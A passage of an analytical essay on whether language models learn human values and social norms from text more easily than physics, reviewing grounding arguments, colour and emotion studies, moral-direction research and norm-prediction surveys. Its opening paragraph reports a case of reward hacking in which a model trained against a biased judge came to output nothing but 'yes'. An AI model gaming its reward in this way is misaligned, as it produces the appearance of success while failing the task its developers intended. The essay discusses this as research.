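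Pressman also trained a model using another model's judgements instead of an answer key. The judge answered yes-or-no questions about the first model's writing, and was more likely to answer "yes" if the writing contained that word. The model being trained first became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote nothing but "yes". Developers normally guard against this by penalising a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. That didn't work here, because a model gives another "yes" a fairly high probability after several in a row.

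A program that checked fall times would have given those pages of yeses no reward. However, the example shows that the judge was bad. Anyone who glanced at the output could tell that training had failed, so it doesn't show that the subject has no right answers. Pressman himself thinks neural networks represent human concepts fairly robustly. Developers can steer a model's training with abstract principles such as freedom, which he takes as strong evidence that models understand those principles.

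Checking answers helps much less with intuitive physics, because somebody first has to produce the answers. Textbook problems come with numbers and often solutions, but no book lists which way each of a thousand boots fell. Developers could film or simulate falling boots and turn the results into questions. The answers would then come from cameras or simulators, so a model's improvement would be weak evidence that it had learned how boots fall from people's ordinary writing.

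### Whether values have a ground truth

The checking argument assumes that nothing can serve as an answer key for values. Jessica Taylor defended a version of this in the discussion of her post *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023). She assumes that the brain contains one or more systems that roughly maximise something, and that evolution strongly influenced what they maximise. She uses "human values" to mean what those systems maximise. Her preferred example is avoiding pain.

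One commenter asked why values of this kind should be harder to pick out than the much more complicated things that large models already learn. Taylor asked in reply what task would reward a system for giving its true estimate of those values. She saw no ground truth to score the estimate against because values are states of mind, whereas anyone can see whether a machine has washed the dishes without breaking any.

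The commenter thought people can also observe a good deal about values, because otherwise children could never learn them. Examples would fail to convey values only if most values were built into the brain, which seemed unlikely given that humans have included both the Jains, who try to avoid harming even insects, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. Developers could simply collect many human judgements and train a model to predict them.

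Taylor agreed that this would work if "values" meant what people would say about their values in various situations. But people misreport what they want, and she thought they would have good reason not to give control of the future to a machine that aimed only at their approval. To find out what they want, a system would have to infer the goals that best explain their behaviour.

By the end, Taylor and the commenter disagreed mostly about which target matters. If the target is a norm, the commenter's proposal works, because people's judgements make the norm what it is. Sophie Bridgers, in an online discussion of how to verify that an AI system is aligned, wrote that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". She added that this information can be hard to elicit, and that deliberation or time for reflection may produce better evidence than snap judgements. But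 if the question is how rude Americans find shoes indoors, the snap judgements of enough Americans are close to being the answer. A developer could reward a model for coming close to survey averages, much as it could reward one for coming close to the correct fall times.

Such a key would be expensive. Strimling and colleagues would have needed about four times as many ratings to halve the standard error in their survey, and someone would have to repeat the survey as manners changed. A program can generate any number of shelf heights and calculate the fall times with little computation, and the answers will not go out of date. Formal physics therefore has a practical advantage over norms, because its answers are easier to check. Its advantage over values in Taylor's sense is much greater, because no survey could supply a key for them.

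### Agreement in print

Physics textbooks from different countries give the same law of gravitation with the same constant, while books about how to live disagree about meat, money, sex and God. A model can predict text better when writers agree. If all writers finish a sentence the same way, the model can give that ending a probability near 1 and bring its loss close to 0. If half the writers finish "eating meat is" with "fine" and half with "wrong", the lowest average loss it can reach on that word is 0.69 (ln 2).

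The model can do better if earlier text, such as the title of a vegan cookbook, reveals who is writing, and the title alone may be enough. Conflicting views therefore give the model more to learn, because it has to track who holds which view, but it can still learn them. A text-only model can learn that vegans and cattle farmers disagree as easily as it learns that French and English speakers use different words for "shoe".

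Physics books agree partly because people have checked their claims by experiment. People once disagreed about whether heavy bodies fall faster, and experiments did a lot to settle the matter. Where physicists have no decisive experiment, as with rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, their books still contradict each other. So agreement and checking are not fully separate advantages. But agreement already helps during pretraining, before any program has checked an answer, because textbooks contain the results of past experiments.

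Conflict between texts matters more to someone who wants to know which writers are right. One participant in the debate under Barnett's post thought the two sides meant different things by "values". In this reading, Barnett's side meant reported values, which are what people say when asked, and MIRI's side meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a machine with this goal would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

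The participant thought anyone could find out reported values by asking GPT-4 or a random person. Working out idealised values would take moral deliberation and new concepts, which the participant judged about as hard as making new scientific discoveries without help, and far beyond GPT-4. The participant also wasn't sure that idealised values were a coherent idea.

Barnett accepts the distinction but thinks reported values are enough for most purposes. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he treats extrapolated volition as something to hope for in an ideal world rather than the minimum humanity needs to survive. He also thinks Yudkowsky's story of the burning building is about ordinary judgements, because it refers to those that "you would make" rather than those of a wiser person. On that reading, the story's long description covers the kind of values a model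 can learn by predicting what people say.

Text can settle many questions about reported values. If a thousand people explain why they eat meat, a model can learn what they think and which reasons they give. Their writing can't show what they would conclude after learning much more and thinking for another fifty years, because they haven't done so. A model might extrapolate from how people have changed their minds before. For example, many societies that once defended slavery came to condemn it, and people wrote down the arguments on both sides. But two models could extrapolate to opposite conclusions about meat and both fit everything that anyone has written. People who start from different values might also keep disagreeing however long they reflected.

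Idealised values are largely what people have yet to work out, though, so it would be unfair to compare them with the settled physics in textbooks. A closer counterpart is unsolved physics, such as how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, which existing text also leaves open. But a future experiment might decide between two theories of gravity, while nobody can give humanity the extra knowledge and reflection and see what it concludes. The participant's comparison with scientific discovery was about ability, so it matters less as models get better at research, but even a more capable model would have no known answers about idealised values to check its conclusions against.

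Agreement between textbooks does little to help a model learn intuitive physics. Probably more people agree that a boot stood on its toe will fall over than have heard of Newton's law, but they agree because they have seen things fall, not because they have read about it. What people write about falling includes cartoon characters who hang in the air after running off a cliff, falling prices, and the mistaken claim about heavy shoes. Textbook publishers pay editors to catch physics mistakes, but nobody does this for everyday writing about boots and boxes.

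## Whether words for feelings and sensations can be understood without a body

People on both sides of the argument so far assume that a model can learn what words mean by reading. Some linguists and psychologists think it can't, or can only in part, because words get their meaning from things outside language. If they are right, a text-only model has an incomplete grasp of both "heavy" and "humiliating", and it is unclear which word it understands less well.

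### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use those expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. For example, a host might greet a guest with "We've just had the carpet cleaned," intending that she take off her boots. The guest works this out from the sentence, the mud on her boots and her guess about what the host wants. Pretraining gives a model only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

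They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well, because people mostly exchange such messages for company and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

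The story has proved a poor forecast about machines. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the bear question, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Text-only models have since become far more practical, as GLM-5.2's skill at web design shows.

Bender and Koller expected some readers to object that the octopus could succeed with enough text. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner that has found general rules in its text doesn't need a stored response for every message. For example, a model can use the equations that apply to any projectile to calculate how far a catapult will throw a coconut.

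Their argument holds up better for reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. The octopus could not find a coconut in a pile of fruit, and reading more telegrams would not help. How much this matters depends on the task. A household robot has to find the boots before it can move them, whereas a chatbot can judge a quarrel described in words without being able to recognise a scowl. Missing reference therefore seems to limit a model more in everyday physics than in norms. The octopus also does better at small talk than at discussing catapults, though its success is shallow because it has learned that people expect praise without knowing what A is proud of.

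The argument is also limited to training on text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that includes more than text, such as a record of whether a message had the effect its sender wanted. Human ratings in post-training may well be data of this kind, because a rater knows what she wanted from the answer. If so, their conclusion applies to the pretrained model but not necessarily to the finished chatbot.

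### Justice and the bigger slice

According to theories of grounded cognition, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou did much to develop, people understand a word when their brains partly re-create the perceptions, movements and feelings they had in past encounters with the thing it names. Someone who reads "boot" faintly reactivates the sight of a boot, its weight in the hand and perhaps the tug of pulling it on.

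*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes evidence that language about actions activates the brain's motor cortex, and that language about colour or movement activates visual areas. But much of this evidence is correlational. The activity might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or a side effect. Only the first possibility would rule out full understanding by a text-only model.

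Abstract concepts may depend on experience as well. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) point out that nobody can see or touch justice, and that people seem to build its meaning from experiences, feelings and social situations. A child might first encounter it when her brother gets the bigger slice of cake. She goes hot with anger and protests, and her father evens out the slices. Years later she reads about courts and constitutions and connects them to what she felt. A text-only model can read about all of this, but it has not had the child's experience. If her anger is part of what "justice" means, the model lacks part of the concept, just as it lacks the feel of a boot's weight.

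The loss could be greater for feelings, because a writer can give the boot's weight as 900 grams but has no such unit for humiliation. On the other hand, novelists have described humiliation at length, and few describe how a boot feels in the hand. The theory does not settle which loss is greater.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth provide a partial test, because they learn about colour mostly from what others say. A common intuition is that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), traces this intuition to the philosopher John Locke.

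Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues found something close to the opposite. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes their experiments with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants, but nearly all of the sighted ones, gave yellow as a common colour for bananas. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also reasoned alike about invented objects from an imaginary island. About half of each group pointed to convention to explain the colours of things like stop signs.

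The blind participants had therefore learned less about the colours of some objects than about how colour works, possibly because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Physical knowledge has similar gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

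In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. The researchers used 40 of the sighted adults as a reference group. The average correlation between an individual's estimates and the reference group's average was 0.72 for the other sighted adults and 0.59 for the blind adults. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individuals in both groups.

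The researchers also paired objects of similar shape, such as the book and the manual, and looked at the difference in the number of colours within each pair. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with blind people's but only 0.23 with sighted people's, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 pairs. This fits the idea that blind people and the model both rely on language, although Hauptman and colleagues think they use it in partly different ways. GPT-4's explanations don't help to test this idea, because it justified one answer as a sighted writer would, by referring to the manuals "I've seen".

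The choice of model is also a problem. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images too. This disagreement matters for interpreting the result from GPT-4, but not the result from the blind participants.

Language may also carry some of the feelings that people attach to colours. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition link colours to emotions much as others do, whether they see a patch of colour or only its name. But they do see colours, even if they confuse some of them. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) provides a stricter test because it included people who became blind early in life. They tend to judge red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly,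 so either seeing colours strengthens the association or language passes it on imperfectly.

Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for text-only models. They lack one sense, but they have hands, get hungry and get embarrassed, and they learn language from people in the room with them. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* adds that the part of their brain that would normally handle vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for learning from words. Their success shows that language can make up for much of a missing sense in someone who has the others, but not what it can do for a learner with no senses.

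### Colour in models trained on text

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT and two similar models, which date from before image training became common and so avoid the uncertainty about GPT-4. The researchers used the names that 51 Americans each gave to 330 colour chips to work out the average position of 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They then put each word into hundreds of simple sentences, recorded each model's internal activity, and checked whether words for similar colours produced similar activity.

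The match was real but modest. The researchers measured it with Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. With the most tightly controlled sentences, BERT's best layer reached 0.24. This means that on comparisons such as whether red is more like orange than blue is like brown, BERT agreed with human vision about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. fastText, a much simpler system for representing words, reached 0.23, so most of this signal is available without a large model.

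Another of their tests gave more impressive results, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted each chip's position in the colour space from BERT's activity for the words people had used to name it. This explained about 76 percentage points more of the variation than the same procedure did with scrambled colours. But the formula was fitted to the true colours, and the same 18 words named both the chips used for fitting and those used for testing. Fitting could therefore have matched "red" to the right part of the colour space even if BERT's activity for "red" was no closer to its activity for "orange" than to its activity for "green".

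### Feelings and sensations in one study

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond colour to cover six senses, five parts of the body and seven other dimensions of meaning. It is the final version of the word-rating study whose preprint compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and it adds two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. People and models rated each word on scales such as how good or bad its meaning is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how much people experience it by smell and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

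When asked about the senses, the models kept responding that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much human beings experience a flower by smelling it, instead of how much "you" do. The ratings are the models' estimates of human experience, much like the estimates that Strimling and colleagues collected of what Americans find appropriate.

In the preprint, GPT-3.5's median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.64 on the seven dimensions that don't directly ask about the senses or movement, and 0.35 on the eleven that do. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. In the final version, all four models did significantly worse on the senses and movement than on the other dimensions. For valence, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Both models reached only 0.64 for arousal, but there was little room to do better, because two separate sets of human arousal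 ratings correlated at only 0.62.

Xu and colleagues again used agreement between individual people as the standard. GPT-4 met it on all seven non-sensory dimensions, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 and PaLM are more relevant here because Xu and colleagues treat them as text-only. Together, these two models met the standard in 6 of 14 comparisons on the non-sensory dimensions and in none of the 22 on the senses and body parts.

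This looks like good evidence that text teaches feelings better than sensations, but the categories don't divide neatly into values and physics. The non-sensory group includes the size of the thing a word refers to, which is a physical property. The sensory group includes interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body, which is close to emotion. In both versions, valence is the dimension nearest to values, and it can be inferred from neighbouring words, since writers put "lovely" near "flower" and "brutal" near "murder". A model can learn from this that "theft" is a negative word without being able to determine whether a father may steal bread for a hungry child.

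Xu and colleagues suggest that the results for movement are poor either because people write less about what their limbs do or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. More text about legs and torsos would help only in the first case.

### Did images help GPT-4?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions related to sight. In the preprint, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual dimension, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on imageability, meaning how easily a word calls up a mental image. To test whether this was part of a pattern, Xu and colleagues used human ratings to calculate how strongly each of the 18 dimensions correlates with the visual one (0.69 for imageability, close to zero for taste). They then used these correlations to predict how much GPT-4 had improved on each dimension.

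It accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. In the Google pair, where Gemini had learned from images and PaLM had not, it accounted for about 26%. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that visual training helped, and that the benefit spread to related dimensions such as touch.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the images, because GPT-4 may also differ from GPT-3.5 in size, training text or post-training. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on imageability than on valence, where it already scored 0.90.

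In the final version of the study, Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their main finding about the senses, but it is a stronger reason for doubt. If a text model matches GPT-4, text alone can produce scores that the earlier analysis seemed to credit to images. A later comparison of two pairs of related models, each with one text-only model and one with vision, also found no advantage for vision.

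### Recognising a feeling and thinking of it

A model that rates words well might still not mention feelings unprompted. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, they ask the model to list four things that come to mind for an abstract word. The instructions give hug, friends, joy and sun as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers sort the answers into sensory or bodily content (hug), social situations (friends), feelings and other internal states (joy), and word associations (sun).

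In the original human study, 32.5% of answers were about internal states and 26.0% were word associations. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 13.5% and 44.7%. The share of answers about internal states was similar for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. For each of the four categories, they correlated the share of human answers with the share of model answers across 293 words, then averaged the correlations. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached about 0.38, against a human ceiling of 0.97. The words were translated from a German study, which might have put the models at a disadvantage. But in another task, which used words and categories from a different study, the best model reached 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92.

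Chlapanis and colleagues found that the models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones but still fell far short of humans, scoring between 0.36 and 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92. This makes their claim that the gap is specific to abstract concepts look too strong.

The models did much better when the question named the dimension. The researchers asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words and three categories that both tasks shared, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

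The rating results for sensations and feelings also depend on a model's size. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models below take only text, and the sizes in their names are in billions of parameters. The internal dimensions are emotion, thought, morality and whether a word is positive or negative.

| Model | Internal | Social | Sensory | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
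| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The smaller models were nearly as good as the larger ones at rating how closely a word relates to emotion or morality, but much worse at rating its relation to colour or taste. This supports the view that values are easier to learn, at least in the sense that a model needs less capacity to learn them. However, the larger models caught up on the senses, and Qwen3 8B did better there than on the internal dimensions. The negative score for Llama 3.1 8B may also mean that it misread the questions about the senses. Size didn't help with movement in either family. The test of moral knowledge was also very easy, since a model only had to know, for example, that "theft" has something to do with morality.

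The difference between rating and listing matters for how people might use a model. If a host asks for a plan to keep her carpets clean, a model might suggest a bench by the door and a sign telling guests to take off their shoes. If she then asks whether the sign could embarrass anyone, the model might mention a guest with holes in his socks or one with a prosthetic leg. The model already had this knowledge, but it helped her only because she asked. Barnett's proposal, in which people consult a model about how good an outcome is, depends mostly on the model recognising what matters when asked. A model that makes plans by itself also has to identify what matters unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues tested lists of associations, not plans, so it is unclear whether the same gap appears in planning.

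Their checks rule out some simple explanations. Asking three leading models for 8 or 12 items instead of 4 hardly helped. Telling them to write what an ordinary person would associate with the word raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34. All three did worse when told to recall moments when they had personally experienced what the word refers to, perhaps because they have no such moments to recall.

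Post-training seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave the pretrained and finished versions of Qwen3 8B the same prompt with three worked examples. The pretrained version scored 0.45 and mentioned internal states in 22.5% of its answers, while the finished version scored 0.36 and mentioned them in 17.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the examples in a prompt easily influence pretrained models. But it suggests that training on text alone leads a model to mention feelings more often than the finished chatbot does, though still less often than people do.

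### Emotions inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain knowledge that the model rarely expresses. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for such knowledge in two of Google's Gemma 3 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, each active only some of the time. For most of the 14 dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. In some cases, the feature tracked people's ratings more closely than the model's own answers did.

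They then turned up some of these features in the smaller model. This raised the share of answers about internal states by 9.4 percentage points and the share about social situations by 14.7, so the features influence what the model writes. But some of them also responded to words outside their category, and forcing a feature to be active doesn't show that the model would use it without intervention.

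Chlapanis and colleagues modelled part of their search on the method of Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who identified directions for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. A direction is a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker, so a model could have one for fear, much as Wentworth expected networks to have one for trees.

A direction for fear is evidence that a model distinguishes fear from other things, which is more than one would expect from Bender and Koller's octopus story. A supporter of grounded cognition can accept this and still say that the model lacks the racing heart that helps give the word "fear" its meaning. The finding also doesn't show what text alone can teach, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images and has been through post-training. Looking for the same directions in a pretrained model with published text data, such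 as Olmo 3.1, would be a more direct test.

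## How well language models predict social norms

A model with an internal direction for fear may still fail to predict that people judge laughing to be worse at a funeral than at a party. Researchers began by testing such predictions on judgements that hardly anyone disputes. They then tested predictions of average ratings of everyday manners, first in the United States and later in 90 societies.

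### Judgements that few people dispute

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. In one example, someone asks a friend to walk the dog, and the model has to decide whether the dog's walk half an hour ago is a reasonable excuse not to. In the wellbeing task, which the researchers call utilitarianism, the model has to choose the more pleasant of two short scenarios, such as eating a sour apple or eating a laundry detergent pod.

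The researchers wanted clear-cut cases. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, other workers judged them again, and the researchers discarded any that caused disagreement. They also took longer stories from an online forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what almost everyone in a few English-speaking countries agrees on, but not that it can tell when people disagree. When the researchers compared disputed stories with undisputed ones, the best model was less certain about the disputed story in only 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

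The 2020 models had learned from text alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues trained most of them further on the test's own labelled examples. The best of these averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version designed to remove superficial clues. Random guessing would average 24%. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, averaged 39% on the ordinary test. These averages look low partly because three of the five tasks gave credit only when a model got a whole group of related examples right.

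One of the models, RoBERTa-large, ordered about 80% of the wellbeing pairs correctly. But it scored winning $100,000 as slightly more pleasant than winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying as better than being in a severe car accident. This is a small example of Soares's worry about Barnett's argument, since a function can be right about most ordinary comparisons and badly wrong about an extreme one.

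Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, studied how much a model learns before it is trained on moral examples. They used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that marks a position in a high-dimensional space. Without using labels, they embedded the wellbeing scenarios and found the single direction along which the positions varied most. They then used the labels to fit a simple formula, mainly to determine which end of that direction was the pleasant one.

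That single direction identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs. BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on the labelled examples, reached 74.6%. With 300 directions, the embedding method's accuracy rose to 81.8%.

The result is less surprising given that workers wrote these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, which made pleasantness a likely candidate for the main difference between them. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of dataset helped their method somewhat. A much cruder system from 2020, which averaged the words of a scenario and ignored their order, got 67.9% after training on the labels. So a system can do much of this task just by learning that "cancer" is a bad word and "tasty" a good one.

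### Moral directions inside models

More recent studies look for finer distinctions than good and bad, often using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these concerns correspond to separable directions in models' internal activity, and that the separation appears during pretraining. This is evidence that not all of a model's moral knowledge comes from post-training. But a model can detect that a story is about loyalty and still fail to predict whether people would forgive the traitor.

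*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between six such directions, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This was higher than for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represented the six concerns as distinct but related. The theory also predicts that the concerns fall into two families, one about protecting individuals and one about binding groups together. The researchers found no sign of this and concluded that the arrangement reflected statistics of the training text. However, their test was very weak, since six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

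People use the word "good" for kind acts, correct grammar and expensive wine, and *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that models partly mix these senses. The researchers measured how strongly each of 68 sentences registered on a model's moral direction and on its grammatical direction, and found that the two scores were correlated. A similar test found a correlation between moral and economic value. Both results held in the pretrained and post-trained versions of three models, so the mixing starts before post-training. A model could therefore rank clear cases of right and wrong correctly even if some of its moral signal came from grammar.

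### Learning someone's values from a few examples

A model might need less feedback to learn what a particular person approves of if it represents actions as similar when people consider them similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that is penalized for taking some candy. Ideally, the robot would learn from this to avoid worse thefts too, without having to try them.

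Researchers adapted 50 actions from the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. One group of people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity ratings from 20 language models and correlated them with people's similarity ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.06 for doc2vec, an old and simple system, to 0.40 for GPT-4.

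They then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of several actions and received that action's morality rating, plus a little noise, as a reward. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions during these steps, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

Wynn and colleagues work out mathematically why the similarities matter. In their simplest case, the program has tried two actions with scores y₀ and y₁, and it estimates the score of a new action as

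ŷ = g(y₀ + y₁)/(v + p).

Here g is the new action's similarity to each of the old ones, p is the similarity of the two old ones to each other, and v is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose the program measures scores relative to the neutral point of 50 and has received −40 for stealing candy and −30 for stealing a coin, with v = 1 and p = 0.75. If it treats pocketing a guest's scarf as very similar to both thefts (g = 0.7), it predicts −28. If it treats the action as barely similar to them (g = 0.1), it predicts only −4 and may have to take the scarf to learn how much people mind.

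The experiment mostly supported this. On the 25 new actions, programs with more human-like similarities made more moral choices on average (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer immoral ones (−0.69). They also earned higher average reward on new actions for eight of nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because that depends on who attempts the action.

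The effect on safety during learning was less clear. For morality and three other qualities, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more actions rated below 50 while they learned. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that seriously bad actions became much rarer.

Models with human-like similarities might also be better models in general. To address this, the researchers gradually mixed people's similarities into each model's own, and every model performed better. As a further check, they used similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. The program then chose immoral actions in about 594 of its 1,000 learning steps, compared with 38 with people's similarities.

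So human-like similarities probably help a program learn values from less feedback, and a program can get them from text to some extent. But the researchers did not have the programs learn a physical property, such as the weight of the objects described, so the similarities might help just as much with physical properties.

### American manners

Most ETHICS questions require a verdict, but behavior can be more or less polite, so Strimling and colleagues used participants' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in those averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings were.

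In August 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. They also rounded the models' estimates and scored them again, because people could answer only in whole numbers.

| Model | Average error | Average error when rounded | Participants beaten | Participants beaten when rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
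| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained more of the variation than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. This means it predicted the relative order of the scenarios slightly better, though its predictions of their exact positions on the scale were slightly less accurate.

Several models made some of the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 4.9. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' low estimates fit reading a novel during the sermon. GPT-5 did not make this mistake and estimated about 8. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. The researchers suggest that films and novels show the kiss more often than the annoyance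 of people sitting nearby. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the pair. A small part of this, roughly 0.1, comes from the survey, because chance differences in who rated a scenario affect every model's measured error in the same way. The rest reflects errors the models share, which makes a second model a poor check on the first. If four models had equally large and independent errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With the average correlation found here, averaging would cut it by only about a fifth.

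### Why it is easy to beat individual people

Olle Häggström's *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) praises the study and argues that the comparison favours people, because what people typically say defines the right answer. This is true of people as a group, but the comparison favours the model over individual participants, because they gave their own opinions while the model estimated the average.

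An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the scenarios in a survey have average ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 6, each equally often. In every scenario, people split into five equal groups, whose ratings are 3 points below the average, 1 point below, equal to it, 1 point above and 3 points above. For whistling in the park, which has an average of 5, the ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If everyone is in each group equally often over the whole survey, each person's average error is (3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 3)/5, or 1.6 points.

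A hypothetical model that missed every average by 1.3 points, at random too high or too low, would still outperform every person. Yet it would explain only about 43% of the variation in the averages, less than half of what GPT-4.5 explained.

The invented ratings in this example vary about as much as those in the real survey. With 40 ratings per scenario, the survey's typical standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40), which is also about the standard deviation of the invented ratings. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates had a 40% larger average error than GPT-4.5's unrounded ones but still beat 96% of participants. Asking people to guess the average rating would be a fairer test.

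*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* uses a more informative measure, the number of people whose average rating would be as accurate as the model's. That study applied it to GPT-4's ratings of words, but Strimling and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation for norms. If errors follow a normal distribution, the average of n new raters would miss the survey average by about 0.8 × √(4/n + 0.1) points. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 corresponds to six or seven people, and Claude Sonnet 4's error of 0.87 to about four. Even GPT-4.5 was much less accurate than a new group of 40 people would be, since their average would miss by only about 0.36.

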